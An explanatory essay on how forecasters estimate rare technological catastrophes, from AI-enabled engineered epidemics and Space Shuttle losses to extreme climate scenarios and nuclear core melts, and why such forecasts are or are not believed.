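# Forecasting Unlikely Technological Catastrophes, and Whether the Public Believes the Forecasts

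## What these forecasts claim and why the speed of change matters

A low-probability, high-impact risk is the possibility of an event that is unlikely in any one year but would do severe harm. A large asteroid strike is a natural example. Technology has added others, such as the loss of a crewed spacecraft, an epidemic started by an engineered virus, and a catastrophe that artificial intelligence (AI) causes or helps someone cause. Forecasters try to estimate the probability of such events, usually so that governments can decide how much effort to put into preventing them. Estimating the probability is harder when a technology is improving fast, because it can change within months.

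A forecast that anyone can check specifies an event, a period and a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* is a typical example. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the chance that human action would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The second figure is a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. Both figures make a year without such an epidemic by far the most likely outcome.

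The virology test measures a capability, which is what a technology can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it that way. The generalists were superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-term, usually geopolitical questions, and the institute chose them for their results in forecasting tournaments. Part of such a record is calibration, which is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often a kind of event has happened in comparable past cases. A car insurer does this when it prices a policy from the accidents of similar drivers, but nobody has a comparable count of epidemics that AI helped to start.

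### Why a small chance can deserve attention

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) defends the risk-management rule that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A rough way to apply the rule is to multiply the probability of a failure by its death toll. A 1 in 10 chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1 in 1,000 chance of 100,000 deaths both come to 100 expected deaths, so someone who takes the first seriously needs a reason to dismiss the second.

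Price argues from the way institutions treat mistakes. He borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's contrast between the emergency room, which treats many healthy people as possible heart attack patients so as not to miss a real one, and the criminal court, which lets some guilty people go so as not to convict the innocent. In each, the burden of proof falls on the side whose mistake would do more harm. With a possible catastrophe, that is the side that wants to dismiss the warning. For AI, he suggests using commercial aviation's accident rate as a ceiling on acceptable risk. Aviation has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He calls this comparison very crude, and it is, because it isn't obvious what would count as one flight of AI.

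One objection is that anybody could then command attention by describing a large enough disaster, however far-fetched. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and Price accepts that the objection is reasonable. His practical answer is to look at who is raising the alarm and what they know. He adds that the probabilities people quote for an AI disaster are far from tiny, but some critics regard those probabilities as guesswork, and his reply depends on them. The appeal to expertise holds up better, particularly if the rule covers only what to investigate and doesn't settle what to ban.

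In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue that a theory of how to choose should not ignore risks below a fixed probability, such as one in a million. Suppose a chemical gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of dying, and a thousand towns of 10,000 people assess it separately. Each town finds about a 1% chance of a death and accepts the risk. Across all ten million people, though, at least one death is close to certain. Lundgren and Stefánsson hold that the same argument defeats a cut-off on expected harm (probability times severity), so it also counts against Price's sliding bar if people apply the bar to one risk at a time.

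### Adding up the years

Small chances build up over time in the same way. Let *h* be the hazard rate, the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The chance of getting through *n* years without it is $(1-h)^n$, so the chance that it happens at some point in those years is

$$1-(1-h)^n$$

At 0.3% a year, thirty years give $1-0.997^{30}$, or about 8.6%. At 1.5% a year they give about 36.5%. (Multiplying the yearly chance by thirty would give 9% and 45%. That is too high, because it counts more than once the cases in which the event strikes in several different years.)

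Both results depend on *h* staying the same for thirty years. NIST's *Exponential*, a page from the American standards institute's engineering handbook, has the continuous version of the formula, $1-e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the failure rate of a component and *t* is time. This is the only lifetime distribution with a constant failure rate. It suits a part that has got past its early faults and has not begun to wear out. It does not suit a technology whose makers release something better every few months. For a rate that moves, NIST recommends cutting the time into short pieces and using the average rate within each. With yearly pieces the chance becomes

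$$1-(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n)$$

and the path of the rate can matter more than its starting point:

| Yearly chance | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% throughout | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| 1.5% throughout | 14.0% | 36.5% |
| 0.3%, doubling every five years | 4.4% | 62.4% |
| 0.3% for five years, 1.5% for ten, then 0.4% | 8.7% | 20.3% |

These paths are illustrations, but the 0.4% is based on a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected the risk to settle at roughly that level, even with more capable AI, if companies protected their models against misuse and the law required screening of orders for synthetic genetic material.

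The first and third rows show how hard it is to tell the two paths apart from experience. A decade with no event has a 97.0% chance on the constant path and a 95.6% chance on the doubling path, so a quiet decade is weak evidence for either. But over the following twenty years, the chance of the event is 5.8% on the constant path and 60.6% on the doubling path.

Hazard rates do change in practice. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) recalculated the risk of losing vehicle and crew at important points in the thirty years of NASA's Space Shuttle flights. The risk fell by almost a factor of ten over the whole programme, but unevenly. It barely fell over the first 25 flights, and it could rise when NASA gave up safety margin for performance. The large reductions came in steps, after engineers learned from the two fatal accidents, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, what most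 needed fixing.

Forecasters expect change in other fields too. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts long-range pandemic forecasts into yearly rates. The specialists' rate for a genetically engineered pandemic nearly doubles between 2023–2030 and 2030–2050, while their rate for a natural one rises by half. Both the specialists and the superforecasters expect the engineered risk to fall after 2050. The margins of error are wide enough that the forecasters may not foresee a rise at all.

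A yearly probability of catastrophe reflects the state of both technology and society at a particular date. Nathaniel Cooke, in an introduction to disaster research for forecasters, complains that they tend to treat catastrophes as matters of chance. Disaster researchers also ask who is exposed to a danger, how vulnerable those people are and how well they can respond. A better vaccine programme could lower the chance that an outbreak kills 100,000 people, even if the technology for making viruses stayed the same.

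### What a slow problem gives the forecaster

Some very rare events can be forecast fairly reliably. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, uses the example of asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how an impact's energy relates to its frequency, so they can extrapolate to large impacts that nobody has seen. They can also estimate the energy at which the damage would become global. Asteroid forecasters have repeated observations of the same system, a known mechanism, and time to correct errors, all of which forecasters of a fast-changing technology may lack.

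Past asteroid impacts are a guide to future ones because the solar system that produces them changes little. Observations of AI go out of date sooner, since a model that researchers tested last year may no longer be the one people use. Price (2022), writing about cold fusion and extreme technological risks, expects such risks to be novel and rare, with so little data that some speculation is unavoidable. Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, finds that there is, fortunately, little empirical evidence on catastrophic risk from AI, so experts fall back on their best guesses.

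Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the unknowns in AI are technological progress and governance, and nobody has equations for how either works. Their argument is about human extinction, which has the least precedent. They concede that extinction forecasts differ from other forecasts in degree, so the argument should be somewhat weaker for narrower harms such as an epidemic or a failed launch, where investigators have at least some past cases and understand some of the physics or biology.

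Rapid change harms forecasts most directly by leaving less time to correct them. Climate researchers have years to notice and fix a projection that drifts from the measurements, though they have still had to retire a prominent scenario. The International AI Safety Report, backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, first came out in January 2025 as an annual publication. By October its leaders had issued an interim update, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year could not keep up. Four months later, in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio, who chairs the report, said that AI was still advancing much faster than the means of managing its risks.

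The epidemic study had the same problem. Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. By then, the relevant figure was the experts' forecast for that scenario, 1.5%, which was five times the baseline. New evidence can also lower estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing a randomised trial of how far AI helps people with laboratory work.

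Rapid change is only one reason these forecasts are difficult. A technology can also be hard to forecast because it is new and poorly understood, even if it hardly changes from one decade to the next. Rapid change adds to the difficulty because old observations become outdated and corrections arrive late. Only the forecasts' track record can show whether this makes them much worse in practice.

### Being right and being believed

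Reliability is how well a forecast, or a method of forecasting, matches what happens. Credibility is how much people believe it, rightly or wrongly. The Space Shuttle provides an example of each without the other.

After the loss of *Challenger*, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He noted that, at the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Harry Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* gives the program's final record as 133 successful missions and two losses. If the chance of loss had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the probability of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about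 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. Two losses are enough to rule out the managers' figure, but too few to establish the true rate, which changed over the years.

So the engineers had a reliable forecast, but the people in charge did not believe it. The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* reports that when the shuttle first flew in 1981, NASA assured Americans that it was as safe as a Boeing 747. The assurance carried the authority of the agency that had put people on the Moon, and it made the public's loss of confidence after the accident worse.

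The managers' disbelief had a history in the Apollo programme. Jones writes that a NASA analysis put the chance of success below 5%, and that the agency's head stopped such work for fear that the numbers would do irreparable harm. When Apollo succeeded, the analysts seemed to have been too gloomy. This apparent error discredited their method inside NASA, and the shuttle's designers worked without it.

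Fast change could itself affect whether people believe the forecasts. If forecasters revise a figure every few months, some listeners will take this as proof that the forecasters never knew, even when each revision was correct. Bengio and colleagues observe that abilities that would have startled people a year earlier soon seem normal, which makes it hard to keep an accurate sense of how fast AI is growing. Price says that those who warn of something without precedent also risk being dismissed as doomsayers before anyone has looked at their evidence.

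People can thus disbelieve an accurate forecast or believe an inaccurate one, so evidence about a forecast's accuracy does not settle whether people believe it, or vice versa. Does fast change make forecasts of unlikely catastrophes less accurate, and does it make people less willing to believe them?

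## How climate risks are forecast, and which part went wrong

Climate change is a good first test of long-range forecasting because researchers have published numerical projections of it since 1970, which can now be compared with decades of measurements. Only the extreme outcomes are unlikely, such as warming of 4°C or more by 2100 (relative to the late nineteenth century) or the collapse of an ice sheet.

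### From emissions to damage

A climate forecast has three stages. Energy modellers first create an emissions scenario, a possible path for greenhouse gases based on assumptions about population, income, technology costs and policy. Climate modellers then use a physical model of the atmosphere, oceans and land to calculate how temperature and rainfall would respond to those emissions. Finally, impact researchers estimate how the new climate would affect harvests, coasts or health.

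This process takes years. In the previous round, going from scenario data to final climate runs took from 2015 to 2020, according to Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. Impact researchers could start only after the runs were finished, when several of the projected years had already passed.

The second stage produces a projection, which gives the warming if emissions follow a stated path. A forecast also needs the chance that emissions will follow it. If the world could take only two paths, *A* and *B*, the chance of an outcome *W*, such as passing 4°C, would be

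$$P(W) = P(A)\,P(W \mid A) + P(B)\,P(W \mid B)$$

Climate models estimate only how likely a level of warming is if emissions follow a given path. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather (2026) puts the chance of warming passing 4°C by 2150 at about 25% if governments keep today's policies and about 60% if they roll them back. The overall chance would be 42.5% if the two paths were equally likely, and 28.5% if the rollback had a 10% chance. The scenarios' designers don't publish probabilities for the paths, so anyone who wants an overall forecast has to choose their own.

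### What the IPCC means by "likely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gives its authors a fixed scale for putting probabilities into words. These are its main terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
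| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so a 5% event is both unlikely and very unlikely. "Likely" is weaker than it may sound. A plan rated "likely" to keep warming below 2°C can have almost a one-in-three chance of failing.

The choice of word can also hide a change in confidence. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, note that the IPCC's 2013 report gave a "likely" range of 3.2–5.4°C for late-century warming under its highest emissions scenario, while the 2021 report gave a "very likely" range of 3.3–5.7°C for a similar scenario. The ranges are almost equally wide, but the first leaves up to a one-in-three chance that warming falls outside it, and the second at most one in ten. So the IPCC had become more confident about how the climate would respond to such emissions. Neither term described the chance that emissions would get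 so high.

The scale is too coarse for the rarest events. The shuttle engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and their managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 would both have counted as "exceptionally unlikely".

### How the temperature projections turned out

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with observed temperatures through 2017. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Ten of the 17 were consistent, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

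A projection can fail because the modellers got the physics wrong or because they assumed the wrong emissions. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues looked at warming per unit of radiative forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other influences cause. They scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide (CO2):

$$\text{implied response} = F_{2\times}\,\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

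Here $\Delta T$ is the warming, $\Delta F$ is the change in human-caused forcing, and $F_{2\times}$ is the forcing from doubled CO2 (3.7 watts per square metre). By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

The best-known case is a projection that the NASA scientist James Hansen and his team published in 1988, the year it featured in testimony to Congress. Of its three scenarios, the one the team thought most plausible overstated later warming by about 54%. Forcing in that scenario also grew 27% faster than it did in reality, mostly because the team expected too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model's response to a given forcing was about 21% too strong, which is within the margin of error. Somewhat more than half of the overestimate came from the assumed emissions.

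The count of 14 flatters the models a little. The margins of error are wide, and several projections from the 1970s matched the thermometer partly because two mistakes cancelled. Their makers ignored the time the oceans take to warm, which made the response too strong, and left out every gas except CO2, which made the forcing too weak. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction, which helped some projections and exposed others. Still, 0.69 is a good score for forecasts that ran for decades, and the group found no general tendency to project too much or too little warming. (This is the record of published models. Dated predictions of a climate apocalypse, several of which have expired, are another matter.)

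The modellers did worse on emissions. The forcing in eight of the 17 projections fell outside the range of later estimates. Most overstated future CO2, and some had concentrations rising up to twice as fast as they did.

### Where climate forecasters lack data

Global temperature is a favourable case for forecasting, because it changes gradually and scientists measure it constantly. They know less about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2. Nobody can measure it directly, since CO2 has not yet doubled and the oceans will take centuries to finish warming in response. In the set of model runs that Hausfather used, which matches the IPCC's assessment, the middle estimate is 3°C and the 5–95% range is 2.0–5.1°C, which leaves a one-in-twenty chance of more than 5.1°C.

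Uncertainty about how the climate and the carbon cycle will respond matters even when emissions are known. Hausfather's central estimate is 2.9°C of warming by 2100 if today's policies continue, with about a 3% chance of reaching 4°C. This calculation fixes emissions, so the 3% comes entirely from that uncertainty. Earlier rounds of modelling left out part of it because every team had to use the same CO2 concentrations. *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019) reports that when researchers instead ran models on the emissions behind the highest scenario, CO2 ended up 44 parts per million higher on average. Most runs in the new round will start from emissions.

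The data are thinnest for tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. Candidates include the West Antarctic ice sheet and the Atlantic currents that carry heat north. No one has measured a modern ice sheet collapsing, so forecasters can't start from a count of past cases. Gavin Schmidt (2019) cites the Antarctic ozone hole as a warning in *The best case for worst case scenarios*. Chemists knew the relevant reactions in theory but did not think them important and left them out of their predictions, so the hole came as a surprise.

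Forecasters have also erred towards alarm. Some predicted the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice in the 2010s by extending an exponential curve. Critics, including Gavin Schmidt, pointed out that this had no physical basis. A better statistical analysis reduced a dramatic estimate of rapid ice loss from Antarctica. Evidence from the distant past can rule out some disasters. Schmidt dismisses an imminent giant release of methane because none occurred in the early Holocene, roughly ten thousand years ago, when the Arctic was warmer than it is now.

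### How a worst case became the expected case

In *The representative concentration pathways*, Van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues (2011) explain how they chose four new pathways for climate modellers to run. They reviewed 324 published scenarios, found 37 that met their criteria, and chose four levels of forcing for 2100: 2.6, 4.5, 6 and 8.5 watts per square metre. They wanted the levels far enough apart for the models to give clearly different results, and an even number of them so that no pathway would look like the obvious middle. RCP8.5, the highest, was near the 90th percentile of scenarios without climate policy. The group warned users not to treat the pathways as forecasts and attached no likelihood to any of them.

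A percentile of this kind ranks a scenario among those that modellers chose to publish. It is not a probability, because modellers may publish many versions of one idea and none of another.

*RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes the highest pathway. It assumes that the world has 12 billion people by 2100, incomes grow slowly, and energy efficiency improves at half its historical rate. Coal use rises almost tenfold. Later accounts say it rises to five or six and a half times its starting level, probably because they count from a later year. The cost of renewable energy falls by less than 10% each time installed capacity doubles. Small differences in that rate compound, so after ten doublings the cost is 35% of its starting level if the rate is 10%, but only 11% if the rate is 20%.

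These assumptions were less strange in 2011 than they look now. McSweeney and colleagues point out that global CO2 emissions had grown by 30% in the previous decade and coal use by nearly 50%. Clean alternatives were also still expensive in most countries.

Of the four scenarios, only RCP8.5 assumed no climate policy, so researchers who wanted to show a future without action naturally chose it. It also appealed to them because strong warming is easier to tell apart from natural variation. A fuller set of scenarios, with several futures without climate policy, came out in 2017, about five years late. By then, Hausfather found, hundreds of papers had called RCP8.5 "business as usual". Riahi's team had used the phrase in 2011 to mean a case at the high end of business as usual, and Riahi later regretted not being clearer.

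Specialists disagreed widely about how likely RCP8.5 was. In 2019 Hausfather cited a survey in which energy experts gave it a 5% chance among futures without climate policy, and a study co-written by the economist William Nordhaus that estimated a 35% chance of exceeding it by 2100. The two estimates assume different conditions, but the gap between them is much larger than anything in the temperature models' record.

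Criticism had begun by then. In 2017 two researchers called the expansion of coal "exceptionally unlikely", and in *Emissions*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) urged scientists to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one. The climate scientist Michael Mann (2020) objected the same day in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, partly because a newspaper opinion piece had already used similar work by Hausfather to dismiss the need for rapid cuts in emissions.

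### Why both ends of the range went

In April 2026 Van Vuuren and colleagues declared the emissions of the old top scenario implausible. They gave three reasons: the cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and the recent trend in emissions, which for a decade had been closer to RCP4.5. Seven new scenarios replace the old set. The warming figures are Hausfather's estimates from a simple climate model, because the full models are still running:

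| Scenario | Path | Warming in 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-low | High until mid-century, then net-zero CO2 by 2100 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-low | Medium until 2040, then net-zero CO2 by 2100 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Warming likely stays below 2°C | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
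| Very low | As close to 1.5°C as is still plausible | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |
| Low-to-negative | A larger overshoot of 1.5°C, then net removal of greenhouse gases | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |

The old top scenario reaches about 4.7°C in the same model, with twice the CO2 emissions of the new High.

The most optimistic of the old scenarios was dropped because it needed emissions to fall rapidly from 2020, and they did not. Its replacement allows 310 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2024 and 2100, compared with about 110 billion in the old scenario. In the new scenario, warming peaks at around 1.8°C before falling, and the chance that the peak exceeds 1.5°C is about 90%. In *The worst-case climate scenario is gone* (Harvey, 2026), Van Vuuren says the world is in a much worse situation than it was 15 years ago.

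Van Vuuren and colleagues still give no probabilities. They require only that each scenario be plausible, meaning its likelihood is not negligible, and they admit that this is a subjective judgment. Others have tried to assign probabilities to emissions, but van Vuuren and colleagues think the methods depend on choices that few researchers share. Jennifer Morris, an energy modeller at MIT, told Harvey that this reluctance made RCP8.5 so easy to misunderstand. She has a good case, because users who get no probabilities will supply their own, as they did with "business as usual". Even a rough range of probabilities, presented along with the disagreement about it, would have made that harder.

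Another complaint is about who makes the judgment. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and critic of RCP8.5, notes that many of the researchers have been central to scenario design for at least two decades (Pielke, in *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee*). The designers did put the new scenarios through two rounds of review, one of them public, before submitting them to a journal that held another open review.

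### The president's post and the scientists' reply

On 16 May 2026 President Donald Trump wrote "GOOD RIDDANCE!" on social media, saying that the United Nations' top climate committee had just admitted its projections were wrong and that Democrats had used them to scare Americans. McSweeney and colleagues replied that the committee, the IPCC, had made no such admission. The scenarios are not predictions, and a separate group of researchers, not the IPCC, designs and owns them.

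That second defence is correct about the 2011 documents but weaker for the papers that followed, because describing RCP8.5 as "business as usual" in effect presented it as a forecast. Trump's administration had made a more accurate version of the criticism a year earlier, in an executive order noting that scientists had warned against presenting RCP8.5 as a likely outcome.

Scientists also disagreed about how much credit climate action deserved. In *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario*, King (2026), a co-author of the new scenarios, attributed the change to climate action. Hausfather, Peters and Forster gave it less credit in *On the death of RCP8.5*. The new Medium scenario projects about 1.7°C less warming than RCP8.5. But scenarios without climate policy had averaged about 3.5°C, so the three credited policy and technology with only about 0.7°C, since the remaining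 1°C had never been likely. They concede that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise, but the average is a fairer starting point than the extreme.

### Did only the fast-changing part fail?

One reading of this history is that the physics held up, but forecasters misjudged technology costs, policy and fuel use, which change much faster. The best evidence is a comparison by Hausfather, who ran the highest scenario from each of four generations through the same climate model. The first three gave between 4.6°C and 4.9°C of warming in 2100, and the new one gives 3.3°C. Since the physics was the same each time, the whole drop comes from the assumptions about society.

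But Hausfather and colleagues estimate that well over half of the 1.7°C gap comes from treating a worst case as the expected one. People had passed the scenario from one research community to the next without the warning that came with it. This was not a failed forecast, and better predictions of solar prices would not have prevented it.

Estimates at the third stage of the chain, the harm from warming, have also changed, but in the other direction. Hausfather and colleagues point out that the IPCC now finds greater risk at a given level of warming than it used to in all five broad categories it tracks. So lower emissions do not rule out the damage that earlier studies projected. This revision came from learning more about harm, and would have been necessary even if energy technology had not changed. The physics of ice sheets and other tipping points has not yet been tested in a comparable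 way.

People can also change emissions in response to a forecast, whereas the climate's physical response to a tonne of CO2 does not depend on what anyone believes. If a warning about coal helps to persuade governments to subsidise solar power, the path it described becomes less likely, and the forecaster looks wrong because people acted on the warning.

With those limits, the argument holds for global temperature. It is discouraging for forecasters of AI or engineered viruses, who depend mostly on the fast-changing part and have no equivalent of the well-tested link between forcing and warming. Nine years passed between the 2017 criticism of RCP8.5's coal use and the scenario's retirement. These forecasters would need to make such corrections much faster, since AI overtook the epidemic study within months.

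## Estimating the chance from past events and component failures

The simplest way to forecast an accident is to use its base rate. If it has happened *k* times in *n* trials, its estimated chance per trial is *k*/*n*. A trial might be one flight or one reactor-year, meaning one reactor running for one year. For catastrophes, *k* is often zero, so the estimate is zero too, but a short record without accidents is no reason to think an accident is impossible.

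### What a clean record can prove

Statisticians deal with a count of zero by asking how high the chance could be before the clean record became surprising. If each trial has chance *p*, the probability of *n* clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives, when *n* is more than about 30,

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. It gives a 95% upper bound, so the true chance may be far lower.

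The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which estimated the danger from American power reactors, counted about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule of three, the chance of a melt was below 1.5% per reactor-year. This bound was little help because the study's own estimate, 1 in 20,000, was 300 times lower. Lowering the bound to that estimate would require 60,000 reactor-years without a melt, which would take 400 reactors 150 years.

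Laplace's rule, from the eighteenth century, gives a single estimate instead of a bound. After *s* events in *n* trials, the chance of an event on the next trial is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

Laplace assumed that before the first trial every chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event to the record. For 200 reactor-years without an event, the rule gives 1 in 202, or about 0.5%.

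The starting assumption matters most when the record is short. After three years without a disaster, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of one in the fourth year, and the exact 95% upper bound on the yearly chance is 63%. Laplace's rule starts by treating a 90% yearly chance of disaster as just as plausible as a 0.01% chance. Hardly anyone would agree with that assumption, but three years of data are too few to correct it.

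### Which past cases count

Both rules need a value for *n*, so someone has to decide which trials to count. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) counted about 300 reactor-years for the largest commercial reactors. They also mentioned about 2,000 reactor-years in the Navy, but considered these of "questionable applicability". Neither group had a melt, so the upper bound is 1% per reactor-year from the commercial record alone and 0.13% from the two combined. Engineers have to judge whether naval reactors are similar enough to commercial ones to include, and their answer changes the bound almost eightfold.

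Counting near misses can help estimate the chance of a disaster, because near misses are more common. At an American-designed reactor in Germany, a test showed that the emergency shutdown system was not working. NRC staff treated this as one failure in 659 reactor-years, or about 0.15% a year. An accident would happen only if the reactor needed an emergency shutdown while the system was broken. If operators test the system every month, a fault goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the chance that the system is broken when it is needed is about 6 in 100,000. That is four or five times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate.

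### Fault trees and event trees

Reactor accidents are rare, but pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to estimate their failure rates. Engineers therefore calculate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of components, using two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches wherever a safety system may work or fail. Each path ends in a safe shutdown or a damaged reactor. A fault tree works backwards from a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. If the failure requires several of these to happen together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one of them is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities, which is nearly exact when they are small.

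Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool it, and each fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together 1 time in 10,000. But a flood could disable both, or a mechanic could make the same mistake on each. Let *β* be the share of a pump's failures that have a cause common to both pumps. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

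With *p* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.05, this is 0.0005 + 0.00009, or about 1 in 1,700. A shared cause behind only 5% of failures makes losing both pumps about six times as likely as if failures were independent. A third pump adds little protection if the shared cause disables all three, because the chance of losing them all is still about 1 in 2,000, compared with 1 in a million if failures were independent.

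Early analysts often assumed that components fail independently. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, cites a 1966 assessment in which General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure at one in a million per year, assuming that three subsystems would each fail independently once in a hundred years. In March 2011 a tsunami simultaneously disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at Fukushima in Japan. Raju calculates that if each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the rest, the chance of losing 12 in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion.

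*Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric? (2021)* points to a related assumption, that the events that start an accident are independent of the condition of the safety systems. Poor maintenance makes both burst pipes and broken pumps more likely, so the assumption fails at the most dangerous plants.

### The 1975 estimate and its critics

The Reactor Safety Study was the first full-scale use of these methods on nuclear power. Earlier estimates of accident probabilities had varied wildly. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, an official named Hanauer wondered whether anyone should attempt the project "till we really know how". Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led the work, which took three years and involved 60 people.

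Rasmussen's team studied two reactors in detail and put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. For the 100 reactors the team expected to be running by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance each year. The team thought the most likely kind of melt would kill nobody. It put the yearly chance of a reactor accident killing 1,000 or more people at 1 in a million, the same as the chance of a meteorite doing so, and printed the comparison in the summary. The team admitted that it could not prove it had included every possible accident, but thought it was unlikely to have missed one that would change the result much.

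After members of Congress complained about the study, the NRC appointed a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis and his colleagues could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that its margin of error, a factor of five either way, was too narrow. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that the findings might be right but nobody could measure whether they were.

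The panel gave the example of three neighbouring control rods all failing to enter a reactor. A single rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three rods fail is one in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred affects all three rods, the chance is one in a million. Rasmussen's team treated these as lower and upper bounds, multiplied them together and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about one in two million, which is 500 times higher. The panel saw no good reason for choosing the square root and wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind".

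The panel also found that no event tree or fault tree can be complete, so every such estimate remains open to revision. But it called the method sound, and the best available where there were enough data. In January 1979, the NRC (1979) accepted both judgments. It withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable, but it supported wider use of the method. The electricity industry's research institute disagreed about the numbers. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concludes that the study understated the risk by less than a factor of four, if at all, and argues that it more likely overstated the risk.

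Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, and operators who misunderstood the leak cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and the Lewis panel had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. The trees had been more useful for finding weak points than for calculating the total risk. The NRC now relies heavily on this kind of risk assessment to regulate reactors.

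### The reactor record since

By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. Raju counts eight reactors in which a significant amount of fuel melted. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, count only the three best-known accidents. Fukushima raises a further problem, because three of its reactors melted after the same tsunami:

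| What counts as an accident | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Any commercial reactor with significant melting | 8 | 1 in 1,906 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 1 in 2,541 |
| Only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima's three reactors | 5 | 1 in 3,049 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 1 in 5,082 |

Raju prefers to count Fukushima as three accidents, because all three reactors contribute to the total years of operation. That is right for a simple accident rate, but counting it as one is better for a statistical test that assumes accidents are independent, since the same tsunami caused all three.

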